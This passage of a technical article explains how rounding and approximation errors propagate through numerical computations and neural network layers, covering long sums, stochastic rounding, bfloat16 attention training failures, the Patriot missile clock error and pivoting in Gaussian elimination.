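# Error propagation in numerical methods and in the layers of neural networks

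## How an error passes through a chain of computations

In numerical analysis, error propagation is what happens to an error after it enters a computation. A computer holds most real numbers only approximately, so almost every addition or multiplication introduces a small error. Later operations enlarge that error, shrink it or pass it on unchanged. This hardly matters for a single sum, but it starts to matter when a program repeats an operation thousands of times and feeds each result into the next repetition, as in weather forecasting or solving large systems of equations. Numerical analysts have studied such chains since the 1940s, when electronic computers first made long ones practical.

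A deep neural network is also a chain of computations. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, often dozens, and each layer works on the previous layer's output, including any errors. One short inequality bounds the error in both numerical methods and neural networks. It involves three quantities. The *local error* is the error that one step or layer introduces when its input is treated as correct. The *accumulated error* is the total difference from the exact result after a given number of steps. The *amplification factor* is the number by which a step multiplies the error it receives.

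### Rounding

Computers store real numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, a fixed number of significant bits and a power of two that sets the scale. With p significant bits, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 2^(1−p) apart, so rounding to the nearest one causes an error of at most half that gap, 2^(−p). Between 2 and 4 the gap doubles, but the numbers are also twice as large, so the bound on the relative error stays the same. This bound is usually called the *unit roundoff*, u, and *Machine Numbers, Rounding Error and Error Propagation*, a set of course notes, derives it this way.

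The standard model of computer arithmetic extends this from storing numbers to calculating with them:

fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u

Here "op" is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and fl(…) is the value the computer returns. Every basic operation gives the exact result with a relative error d no larger than that of one rounding. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, note that the IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic guarantees this and slightly more, since it requires the correctly rounded value. The model limits the size of d but doesn't specify its sign. It fails at the ends of a format's range, where a result may overflow or become too small for any relative bound to hold.

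Higham (2022), in *Numerical stability of algorithms at extreme scale and low precisions*, lists these values for four common formats:

| Format | Total bits | Significant bits | Unit roundoff u | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 (double precision) | 64 | 53 | 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.80 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| fp32 (single precision) | 32 | 24 | 5.96 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.40 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 (half precision) | 16 | 11 | 4.88 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.55 × 10⁴ |
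| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 3.91 × 10⁻³ | 3.39 × 10³⁸ |

The two 16-bit formats divide their bits differently between range and precision. Bfloat16 gives up significant bits to cover roughly the range of fp32. This leaves it with about three decimal digits of precision, compared with eight for fp32 and sixteen for fp64, according to *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*. One operation in bfloat16 can be wrong by 0.4%. Programmers accept this because low precision is fast. On the NVIDIA V100, which Higham describes, specialised matrix units run half-precision arithmetic eight times as fast as the chip runs single precision.

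### Sensitive problems and sound methods

A computed answer can be wrong in two senses. Its *forward error* is its distance from the exact answer. Its *backward error* is the smallest change to the input for which the computed answer would be exactly right. Suppose a program returns 1.4 for the square root of 2. The true root is 1.41421…, so the forward error is about 0.014. But 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96, so the backward error is 0.04. (Forward error has nothing to do with a network's forward pass, nor backward error with backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing how a network's weights should change in training.)

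Backward error measures a method's error as a change in its input. Higham (2020), in *What Is Backward Error?*, credits James Wilkinson with developing the idea in the 1950s and 1960s and explains why it is useful. Input data usually carry some uncertainty already. If the backward error is no larger than that uncertainty, the method's answer is as good as anyone could expect, because the true data might well be the slightly different data for which the answer is exact.

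What connects the two measures is the *condition number*, which describes how strongly the exact answer to a problem reacts to small changes in its input, whatever method one uses. In relative terms it is the percentage change in the answer per one percent change in the input, in the worst case and for small changes. The rule of thumb is:

forward error ≲ condition number × backward error

Subtraction shows why both factors are needed. A calculator that keeps five significant digits stores 1.00123 as 1.0012, a relative error of about 0.00003. If it then subtracts 1, it gets 0.0012, and the subtraction adds no error of its own. The exact answer is 0.00123, so the result is off by 2.4%. *Problems and conditioning*, a section of an online textbook that works through a very similar pair of numbers, gives the condition number of adding a constant c to x as |x| / |x + c|. Here that is 1.00123 /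 0.00123, or about 814, and multiplying it by the relative error of 0.00003 gives 0.024, which matches the 2.4%. The calculator's answer is exactly right for the stored input, which differs from the real one only in the sixth digit. A better subtraction routine would not help, because that digit was lost before the subtraction began.

A large forward error alone is not enough to tell whether the method or the problem caused it. Conditioning is a property of the problem and its data, as Higham (2020) explains in *What Is a Condition Number?*, while stability is a property of the algorithm. His *What Is Numerical Stability?* (2020) defines an algorithm as backward stable if its backward error is always at most a modest multiple of the unit roundoff u, and as forward stable if its forward error is never much worse than the condition number times u. Backward stability implies forward stability,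 but the converse is false.

### A neural network as a composition of layers

In the simplest kind of network, each layer takes in a vector z (a list of numbers) and computes φ(Wz + b). The numbers in the matrix W are the *weights*, and those in the vector b are the *biases*. Both are set during training and stay fixed while the network is in use. The *activation function* φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the network as a whole is a composition of its layers' functions.

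Many deep networks use *residual connections*, in which a layer adds its result f(x) to its input x instead of replacing it, so the output is x + f(x). In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every layer adds its output to the same running vector, called the *residual stream*.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the last layer, it produces *token scores*, one number for each token in its vocabulary. It then *chooses a token*, either by taking the one with the highest score or by drawing at random with probabilities computed from the scores. The *logit margin* is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Running a model repeatedly on its own outputs is called a *rollout*. A long answer is therefore produced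 by a chain of model runs, each of which is a chain of layer computations.

### The error recurrence

A numerical program produces its own rounding error and amplifies the errors in its inputs. In *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis*, Kellison (2025) builds a programming language around this distinction. The recurrence has one term for each of these two sources of error.

Write xₙ for the exact result after n steps, yₙ for the computed result, and Eₙ for the distance between them, the accumulated error. At step n the exact chain applies a function F to xₙ₋₁. The actual computation applies an imperfect version of it, G, to the only input it has, yₙ₋₁. Now add and subtract F(yₙ₋₁), which is what a perfect step would make of the imperfect input:

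yₙ − xₙ = [G(yₙ₋₁) − F(yₙ₋₁)] + [F(yₙ₋₁) − F(xₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket compares the imperfect step with the perfect one on the same input. That is the local error; call its size β. The second bracket compares two runs of the perfect step on inputs that lie Eₙ₋₁ apart, and its size is at most α × Eₙ₋₁, where α is the amplification factor. The length of a sum of two vectors never exceeds the sum of their lengths, so:

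Eₙ ≤ α Eₙ₋₁ + β

If the bound has to hold for errors of any size, α must be the *Lipschitz constant* of the step, the largest factor by which F can stretch the distance between any two inputs. If the errors are known to be small, α can be the largest factor by which F stretches distances near the current input, which is often much smaller.

The intermediate term must be F(yₙ₋₁), which uses the perfect step, because the rounded step G has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can send two almost identical inputs to outputs a fixed distance apart. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) makes this point and gives a computer-checked proof of a recurrence of the same form for ordinary feed-forward networks. For ReLU networks of the size Murray tested, running in fp32, a layer's amplification factor is very nearly the spectral norm of its weight matrix,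 which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The local error grows with the size of the numbers passing through the layer. In fp16, the rounding terms increase both coefficients in the recurrence, and the bound became too large to be useful for these networks.

*Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (El arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) applies the recurrence to the relative error in each number. A layer's amplification factor is then the product of two condition numbers, one for the activation function and one for the weighted sum that feeds it. The weighted sum's condition number is large when big positive and negative terms nearly cancel. The activation function's condition number never exceeds 1 for ReLU or for tanh, another common activation function, as long as the errors are small.

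Applying the inequality repeatedly from a correct start shows where each contribution ends up. After three steps,

E₃ ≤ α₃α₂β₁ + α₃β₂ + β₃

and the pattern continues: the amplification factors of all the later steps multiply each local error. If α and β are the same at every step, the bound after n steps is β(1 + α + α² + … + αⁿ⁻¹). With a local error of 0.000001, it develops like this:

| Amplification factor | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
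|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0000065 | 0.0000099 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| 1.1 | 0.000016 | 0.0012 | 0.14 |

After ten steps the rows are still close together, so a short test would hardly distinguish them. With a factor α of 0.9, the error levels off at β/(1 − α), which is ten times the local error β. Older errors shrink with each step, and the last ten steps contribute about 65% of the total. With a factor of 1, errors neither shrink nor grow, so the total error is the number of steps times the local error.

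If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 and adds the same local error, the total error after 100 steps is almost 140,000 times the local error. The first ten steps account for about 61% of it. Making every step ten times more accurate allows only about 24 more steps before the total error reaches its previous size.

An error can grow with depth even in a network with residual connections, which add a layer's input x to its output f(x). If f stretches small differences by at most a factor of ρ, then x + f(x) stretches them by at most a factor of 1 + ρ. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) uses this bound for each block of a transformer. If ρ is 0.1, for example, the bound is 1.1 per block. More generally, Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues note in *LAMP* (2026) that rounding analysis of deep networks leads to worst-case bounds that grow exponentially with depth.

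The actual error is often smaller than this suggests, because the recurrence is an inequality and can greatly overestimate it. Suppose one step doubles the horizontal part of a vector and halves the vertical part, and the next step does the reverse. Each has an amplification factor of 2, so the bound allows an error to grow fourfold. But the two steps together return every vector to where it started, so an error in the input keeps its original size. Condition numbers multiply exactly along a chain of functions of a single number, but in several dimensions the corresponding product is only an upper limit, as Beltrán, Noferini and Vannieuwenhoven (2021) prove in *When can forward stable algorithms be composed stably?*. The recurrence can also overestimate the error because it adds local errors as if they all had the same direction, and in practice many of them cancel.

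Conversely, a method can be unstable even when each of its steps is stable. Beltrán and colleagues give the example of fitting a line or curve to data by least squares. One standard method multiplies the data matrix by its own transpose and then solves the resulting equations. Both steps are stable, but the multiplication squares the condition number. A problem with condition number 10,000 therefore becomes one with condition number 100 million before the equations are solved, and for some inputs the method as a whole is unstable.

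The recurrence uses forward errors because they can always pass from one step to the next. Using backward errors would leave the problem's sensitivity out of the recurrence, but in general they cannot be passed on this way. Beltrán and colleagues consider computing (x² + 1)/3 in fp64. Squaring and adding 1 is backward stable, and so is dividing by 3. At x = 0 the computer returns the stored value of 1/3, which is slightly less than 1/3. No real x gives an exact result below 1/3, so the backward error does not exist, even though the forward error is tiny.

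### Three things called "error" in a network

People who work on neural networks use "error" to mean at least three things. The first is *rounding*, the difference between a network's output on real hardware and the output the same weights would give in exact arithmetic. The standard model above covers only this difference.

*Imperfect approximation* is the difference between the function a network computes in exact arithmetic and the function its makers wanted it to compute. The well-known theorems that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function concern only this difference. They assume exact arithmetic, so they do not apply directly to networks on actual computers, as *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) points out. For a trained network, *Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (2019) bounds the difference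 by adding up three errors: the error that even the best network of the given size would have, the error from training that doesn't find the best weights, and the error from seeing only a finite sample of data.

Classical computing has the same two kinds of error, approximation and rounding, and reducing one can increase the other. To estimate the slope of a function f at x, a program can compute (f(x + h) − f(x))/h for a small h. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to h, but the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so the rounding error grows as u/h. In fp64, for a function whose value and curvature are both around 1, the total error is smallest when h is about 0.00000002. The error is then about the same size as h, some hundred million times larger than u, and a smaller h would increase it. Rounding can occasionally reduce error instead. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025),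 a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, describes a network that approximates a sudden step from one value to another to within a small tolerance. If the hardware rounded values below that tolerance to zero, the approximation would become exact.

A numerical error doesn't always cause a *wrong output*, because the output of a classifier or a language model is a choice, and scores can shift a good deal without changing which one is highest. If every token score is off by less than half the logit margin, the top token stays the same, and a model that always picks the top token makes the same choice as it would have without the error. If the margin is 0.02, errors just above 0.01 in opposite directions on the top two scores are enough to switch the choice. A changed choice isn't necessarily a mistake, since the original choice may have been wrong. A model can also give a false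 answer with a large margin and no rounding error.

Murray took a small fp32 classifier of handwritten digits, added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and gave the output layer a bias that cancels the addition. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. In fp32, however, numbers just below a million are 0.0625 apart, and the difference between the rounded and exact outputs grew by about six orders of magnitude. Accuracy on test images fell only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%. An existing checking tool, which assumes exact arithmetic, still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as safe from small changes to the input, but for 24 of those Murray found a permitted change that altered the answer. The same search found no such changes in the original network.

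The ten cases below involve different mixtures of rounding, approximation and wrong outputs. For each, we ask how much error enters at a step, how later steps affect it, and how much of it reaches the output.

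## Long sums: rounding errors that cancel and rounding errors that drift

To add up a long list of numbers, a program keeps a running total and adds one number at a time. Each addition passes on any existing error unchanged, so the amplification factor is 1 and the accumulated error is the sum of the local errors. Its size depends mostly on whether the local errors have mixed signs and cancel or share a sign and add up.

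Neural networks contain many such sums. Every weighted sum in a layer is one, and so is every trained weight, because training adds thousands of small updates to it.

### The worst case

Under the standard model, each addition multiplies its exact result by a factor 1 + δ, where δ is no larger than the unit roundoff u. A number that passes through n additions therefore ends up multiplied by (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)…(1 + δₙ). No factor exceeds 1 + u, which is slightly less than 1/(1 − u), so the product is at most 1/(1 − u)ⁿ. Since (1 − u)ⁿ is at least 1 − nu, the product exceeds 1 by at most

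1/(1 − nu) − 1 = nu/(1 − nu)

as long as nu is below 1. It falls short of 1 by at most nu. The same limit applies to every number in the list, so the error in the total is at most nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the numbers' absolute values. (A plain sum of n numbers needs only n − 1 additions. In a weighted sum, the multiplication by the weight supplies the remaining factor.) If the numbers are all positive, this is a bound on the relative error. If large terms of opposite sign nearly cancel, the sum has a large condition number and the relative error can be much larger.

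In fp64 the bound for a million additions is about one part in ten billion. In bfloat16, where u = 1/256, it reaches 100% after 128 additions. The denominator reaches zero at n = 256 in bfloat16 and at n = 2,048 in fp16, and from there on the bound no longer applies. More complicated proofs can avoid the requirement that nu < 1, but the resulting bound is still too large to be useful.

### The square-root rule

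The worst case requires every rounding error to have the largest possible size and the same sign. If the signs are random, the total error behaves like a random walk, and n steps of size u typically end about √n × u from the start. Wilkinson was already using a rule of thumb based on this in 1961, replacing n in an error bound with its square root. For a million additions in fp32, that lowers the estimate from 6% to 0.006%.

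Higham and Mary proved a version of the rule in 2019. They assume that the rounding errors are independent of one another and average zero. They don't assume any particular distribution, and n need not be large, as it had to be in earlier arguments that relied on the central limit theorem. Under these assumptions the product of the n factors differs from 1 by at most

exp(λ√n u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1, or roughly λ√n u

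with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). One can choose λ freely, and a larger value gives a looser bound that holds with more certainty. The probability is at least 73% for λ = 2, 97.8% for λ = 3 and 99.93% for λ = 4.

The proof starts by taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of 1 + δ is within u²/(1 − u) of δ, so each term in the sum averages almost zero and is at most u/(1 − u) in size. By Hoeffding's inequality, if n independent terms are each at most c in size, the probability that their sum differs from its expected value by ξ or more is at most 2 exp(−ξ²/(2nc²)). Setting ξ = λ√n u makes n cancel, so this probability bound doesn't get worse for longer sums. Exponentiating then gives a bound on the product.

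For a whole sum, all n of these products must stay within the bound at once, which requires a somewhat larger λ. With 256 numbers in bfloat16, λ = 5 gives an error of at most 37% with probability 99.8%. That is poor accuracy, but the worst-case bound gives no limit for a sum this long.

In practice the errors are smaller still. Higham and Mary ran 5,000 weighted sums in fp32 with random entries between 0 and 1. The bound with λ = 1 held in all but one, and the errors grew like √n, as predicted. With entries between −1 and 1 the errors hardly grew, because positive and negative terms offset each other, which keeps the running total small and therefore each rounding error small. In fp16, sums of a thousand terms had errors of around 1%, although the worst-case bound could not guarantee a single correct digit. Higham and Mary also solved 944 linear systems with matrices from real applications,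 and the bound with λ = 1 failed for one of them.

### When the same error repeats

In two of Higham and Mary's experiments, the error exceeded the bound. In one, every number in the sum was the same, so the rounding errors were not independent. The same thing happens when 1.25 is repeatedly added to a running total in bfloat16. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 numbers are 1 apart, so each addition raises the total by 1, which is 0.25 too little. Between 256 and 512 they are 2 apart, so each addition raises it by 2, which is 0.75 too much. The error is identical at every step until the total crosses a power of two. In Higham and Mary's test, the accumulated error grew in proportion to n, so no fixed λ would make the bound hold for every n. Huskey and Hartree had seen rounding errors reinforce each other in a similar way in the 1940s, while solving differential equations on ENIAC, one of the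 first electronic computers.

On 25 February 1991, a repeated error contributed to an American Patriot air defence battery's failure to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to how the software measured time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the software converted the count to seconds with only 24 bits of precision.

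In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, like 1/3 in decimal. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the stored value was too small by about one part in a million. That is an error of roughly 0.0000001 seconds per tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the radar's search area (metres) |
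|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target was outside the area where the radar was looking. There was only one rounding error here, in the stored value of 0.1, and the growing count multiplied it. The square-root rule does not apply, since nothing varies from tick to tick that could cancel. (Errors with a common cause also complicate predictions about long generated answers, which a later section takes up.)

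Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking a missile depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by the same proportion, their difference is too small by only one part in a million, so the error should have cancelled. But during the Gulf deployment, programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine without inserting it everywhere the program needed it. The software therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the error no longer cancelled.

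Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. Four days before the attack, the Army warned Patriot users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Skeel adds that there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the barracks.

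### Totals that stop growing

Higham and Mary's other failure came from summing 100 million positive terms in fp32. The error grew like √n up to about a million terms, and then much faster. By that point the total was so large that many new terms were less than half the gap between neighbouring fp32 numbers, so rounding to nearest dropped them. This is called *stagnation*. The errors no longer average zero, because every dropped term makes the total too small.

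Counting in bfloat16 is the clearest example. Adding ones is exact up to 256. The next total should be 257, but bfloat16 numbers in this range are 2 apart, and 257 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258. Under the usual rule, ties round to the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which is 256. The next addition starts from 256 again, so the total never changes. After 10,000 additions it is still 256, an error of 97%, even though no addition had a relative error above 1/256. In fp16 the count stops at 2,048.

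The order of the additions affects the rounding error. If a program adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the pairs' totals in pairs, and so on, 1,024 ones give exactly 1,024 in bfloat16, and each number passes through only ten additions. Optimised libraries often add this way or keep the running total in a more precise format, so the error in a long sum on real hardware may be far smaller than the step-by-step bounds.

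### Rounding at random

*Stochastic rounding* prevents stagnation without changing the format. It rounds to one of the two neighbouring numbers at random, with probability proportional to closeness. In the counting example, 257 becomes 256 or 258 with equal probability. Between 512 and 1024, where neighbours are 4 apart, each added 1 has a one in four chance of raising the total by 4. The total therefore rises by 1 on average each time. After 10,000 ones its expected value is 10,000, though a typical run would be off by about 5%.

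Connolly, Higham and Mary, in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* (2020), proved that the square-root rule always holds with stochastic rounding. The errors are not independent, since each one depends on the running total and so on the earlier errors. But each error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, and this weaker condition is enough for the proof.

With stochastic rounding, a single error can be almost twice as large as with rounding to nearest, and the same calculation can give different results on different runs. For sums of terms with mixed signs, where rounding to nearest has little bias, Connolly and colleagues found stochastic rounding slightly less accurate.

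Stagnation matters in training because the updates are often tiny compared with the weights. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) gives a median weight size of 0.025 for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. Near that value, rounding to bfloat16 discards any change below about 0.00006. Training programs usually keep a master copy of the weights in fp32 for this reason, but the copy that generates text may still be in bfloat16. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) found that only 0.4–0.5% of the weights in that copy changed at each step of reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own scored answers. Most updates still reach the copy eventually, because the master copy keeps accumulating them. A steadily drifting weight takes 50 to 200 steps to reach the next bfloat16 value. The first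 paper found that with stochastic rounding, bfloat16 training improved as fast as fp16 training in models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. With ordinary rounding it lagged at first, though it usually caught up on competition mathematics tests.

The same bias can affect a trained model while it generates text. Some language models combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry a stored state from one token to the next. For each token, such a layer shrinks the old state slightly, adds new information and stores the result. In exact arithmetic an old error would fade, because the amplification factor is below 1. But if the state shrinks by less than about 1/512 of its value per token, rounding to nearest in bfloat16 restores the old value.

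*Lost in Rounding* (Weng, Chen and Liu, 2026) tested six such models on 590 mathematics problems. Storing the state in bfloat16 instead of fp32 lengthened the average answer of five of them by 7% to 27%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the number of answers that hit the length limit rose from 118 to 223, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 70.8%. Quadrupling the limit recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, and most of the answers that still didn't finish were repeating in exact loops.

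Stochastic rounding to the same 16 bits restored the accuracy to 87.6%, and it removed the extra answer length in four of the five affected models. In the fifth, answers stayed about 5% longer, and the authors could not identify why. An earlier study found that stochastic rounding reduces the error in the stored state only threefold, so the bias seems to do more harm here than the size of the error. Precision also matters, since ordinary rounding in fp16 had a much milder effect in the one model where the authors tried it.

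Removing bias isn't always worth the extra noise. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training in a 4-bit format, where rounding errors are large. Stochastic rounding of the gradients, which determine the weight updates, kept training stable. But stochastic rounding of the weights or of the values passed between layers made training diverge, possibly because it adds more error per rounding than rounding to nearest does.

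### Flash attention: how rounding errors acquire a common sign

Rounding to nearest can also be biased when the sum never stagnates, if the data have certain patterns. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced one such case from a single addition to the collapse of a training run. For over two years, users had reported that GPT-2, a small language model, could train normally in bfloat16 for several thousand steps before its loss (the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce) suddenly shot up. These failures occurred with flash attention, a widely used method for computing attention with less memory.

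Attention lets each token draw on information from other tokens. It compares the token's *query* vector with the other tokens' *key* vectors to get scores, subtracts the highest score from all of them and exponentiates the results. It uses these as weights in a sum of *value* vectors, then divides the sum by the total weight. To save memory, flash attention keeps the rounded output and reuses it to compute a correction term for the gradients.

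Qiu and Yao narrowed the failure down to the second layer and then to the weighted sum of value vectors. Computing only that sum in fp32 was enough to keep training stable. In bfloat16, the error built up as follows:

1. The highest score minus itself is 0, and its exponential is exactly 1. If several tokens tie for the highest score, several value vectors enter the sum with a weight of exactly 1. In the affected positions, most of their entries were negative.
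2. Adding two negative bfloat16 numbers of similar size can produce one bit too many. If that extra bit is 1, the result is halfway between two bfloat16 numbers, and the tie rule would normally send such cases in both directions. But the sum also contains many tiny terms, which push the result just past halfway, so it rounds to the more negative number. In one example −4.70399 became −4.71875. When the extra bit is 0, the error has the opposite sign but is much smaller.
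3. The correction term multiplies the output by the incoming gradient, which was also negative in those positions. A negative error times a negative gradient is positive, so the correction term was consistently too large.
4. Each token's error changes the query weights in a direction that depends on the keys and the layer's input. These directions were very similar across tokens and training steps, so the errors kept pushing the weights the same way until the loss exploded.

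The paper tests this explanation by changing the number that attention subtracts from the scores. In exact arithmetic, subtracting any constant gives the same result. When several scores tie for the highest, the modified version subtracts a larger number, so that no weight is exactly 1. With this change, the small GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without failing under two optimisers, and a medium-sized one trained for 100,000. Subtracting a slightly larger number every time would not work, because the weights themselves would then be rounded in a consistent direction. The experiments cover one kind of failure in one family of models, and according to the paper, larger models and other formats need further study.

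Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, found that the fix does not work in every setting. They trained a 450-million-parameter model with a newer version, FlashAttention-3. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens, and then the gradients grew a thousandfold. With Qiu and Yao's released code, the loss stopped improving early on because the changed subtraction made many of the weights too small to represent. Chen and colleagues ended that run at 13.2 billion tokens.

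Part of the trouble was again an error in the saved output, this time from a step that merged two operations into one rounding. Fixing it stopped the explosion, but in the affected layers the typical error in the query gradient was still more than twice the gradient. The remaining error came from rounding the gradients of each token's scores to bfloat16. These gradients should add up to exactly zero, so that anything all the keys have in common drops out, but rounding leaves a small remainder that multiplies the keys' common part. In a four-key example in the paper, the remainder is only −3/1024, but the keys share a coordinate of 65,536, and a gradient that should be 0 comes out as −24. Restoring the zero sum after rounding reduced the error to 0.34%, and the model reached the same final loss as with fp32 attention, though each step took 4.7% longer.

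Unbiased rounding does not guarantee stable training either. In *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 390-million-parameter model with 8-bit attention and rounded the attention output stochastically. They computed the correction term either from the rounded output of the forward pass or from a new copy, made by rounding the original output again with new random numbers. Both copies are unbiased and equally accurate on average. In all three pairs of runs, training failed with the reused copy and succeeded with the new one; in the first pair, the final losses were 7.31 and 3.26. The reused copy's rounding error had already affected the loss, so the incoming gradient could depend on that error, and the product of the error and the gradient need not average to zero.

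## Gaussian elimination: a method that is unstable in theory and reliable in practice

In a long sum, each addition passes the existing error on unchanged. Each step of Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve a system of linear equations, can double the numbers it works on, and larger numbers bring larger rounding errors. For 1,000 equations, the numbers can grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰ in the worst case. Some matrices reach this worst case, but the method almost never fails in practice.

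### Elimination and pivoting

A system of n equations in n unknowns has the form Ax = b, where the matrix A holds the coefficients and the vector x the unknowns. Elimination removes the first unknown from all the other equations by subtracting multiples of the first equation from them. It then uses the second equation to remove the second unknown from the equations below it, and so on. After n − 1 steps the last equation contains only one unknown. The program solves for it, then works upwards, substituting the values it has found into each equation to get the next unknown.

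Each elimination step uses one coefficient, the *pivot*, to cancel the ones below it, and a small pivot can cause large errors. Take the equations 10⁻²⁰s + t = 1 and s + t = 2, whose solution has both s and t very close to 1. To remove s from the second equation, a program subtracts 10²⁰ times the first, which leaves (1 − 10²⁰)t = 2 − 10²⁰. In fp64 this rounds to −10²⁰t = −10²⁰, so t = 1, and the first equation then gives s = 0. The error in s arises because rounding removed the 1 and the 2 that came from the second equation. If the program swaps the two equations first, the multiplier is 10⁻²⁰ and the computed values of s and t are both 1.

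At each step, *partial pivoting* finds the remaining row whose entry in the current column has the largest absolute value, and swaps it into the pivot position if it is not already there. No multiplier is then larger than 1 in absolute value. The standard solvers in MATLAB, Julia and Python's NumPy use partial pivoting.

The entries can still grow. Each new entry is an old entry minus a multiplier times an entry of the pivot row, so a step can at most double the largest entry. The *growth factor*, ρ, is the largest entry at any stage of the elimination divided by the largest entry of A. Elimination takes n − 1 steps, so ρ is at most 2ⁿ⁻¹.

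### Wilkinson's matrix

James Wilkinson found a matrix that reaches this limit for every n. It has 1s on the diagonal and down the whole last column, −1s below the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For n = 5 the equations are:

```
 x₁                + x₅ = b₁
−x₁ + x₂           + x₅ = b₂
−x₁ − x₂ + x₃      + x₅ = b₃
−x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄ + x₅ = b₄
−x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄ + x₅ = b₅
```

All entries in the first column have size 1, so partial pivoting has no reason to swap anything. The first step adds the first row to each of the others. This clears the first column and turns the 1s at the right-hand end into 2s. The middle columns stay as they were, because the first row has zeros there. The second step adds the second row, which now ends in 2, to the rows below it, and the pattern repeats. The last column develops like this:

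| Row | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The corner entry ends at 16, or 2⁴, and in the n × n version it ends at 2ⁿ⁻¹. MathWorks' *Gaussian Elimination with Partial Pivoting* describes a run with n = 53, where the corner entry reached 4.5 × 10¹⁵. With the computed solution, the two sides of the equations differed by about 4 × 10⁻⁵ relative to the size of the matrix and the solution, when a difference near 10⁻¹⁶ is normal. Swapping the first two rows of the matrix reduced the corner entry to 2 and the difference to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

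The error here comes from the method, since the problem itself is not sensitive. Trefethen (2026), in *Instability of Gaussian elimination is exponentially rare (proof of partial result)*, gives a similar 50 × 50 matrix with −0.9 in place of −1. Elimination in fp64 loses about 12 of the 16 digits. QR factorisation, a slower method that avoids growth, gets nearly all of them right.

### From pessimism to backward error

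The first people to analyse elimination on a large scale expected it to fail. The statistician Harold Hotelling predicted in 1943 that rounding errors would grow exponentially, and John von Neumann and two colleagues made the same prediction in 1946. Von Neumann changed his mind within a year. In 1947 he and Herman Goldstine published an analysis that Goldstine later called the first modern paper on numerical analysis. Urschel's *Numerical Stability in Gaussian Elimination* states that they could prove stability only for symmetric positive definite matrices, an especially well-behaved class. Alan Turing published his own analysis in 1948. Dopico's *Alan Turing and the origins of modern Gaussian elimination* (2012) notes that elimination was the first numerical algorithm to have its rounding errors analysed.

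The recurrence in the first section makes the pessimism about Gaussian elimination easy to understand, because if every step can double an error, the product of these factors over all the steps is enormous. In 1961 Wilkinson published a general analysis that avoids this product by looking for a matrix for which the computed solution is exact.

The entry in row i and column j starts as the original coefficient, and each step subtracts one product from it, so it behaves like the running totals in the previous section. If rounding adds a small δ at some step, the result is the same as if the original coefficient had been larger by δ and that rounding had not happened. Viewed as changes to A, the rounding errors in each position therefore add up, and no later step multiplies them. Each error is at most a small multiple of u times the largest number in the calculation, so the error bound depends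 on the growth factor.

For the whole solution process, the computed answer x̂ exactly satisfies

(A + ΔA)x̂ = b, with ‖ΔA‖ ≲ 3n³ρu‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values along any row. The constant 3 comes from Ipsen, in *Numerical Stability of Linear System Solution Made Easy*. Higham (2011), in *Gaussian Elimination*, calls the cubic term pessimistic and suggests its square root as a more realistic value.

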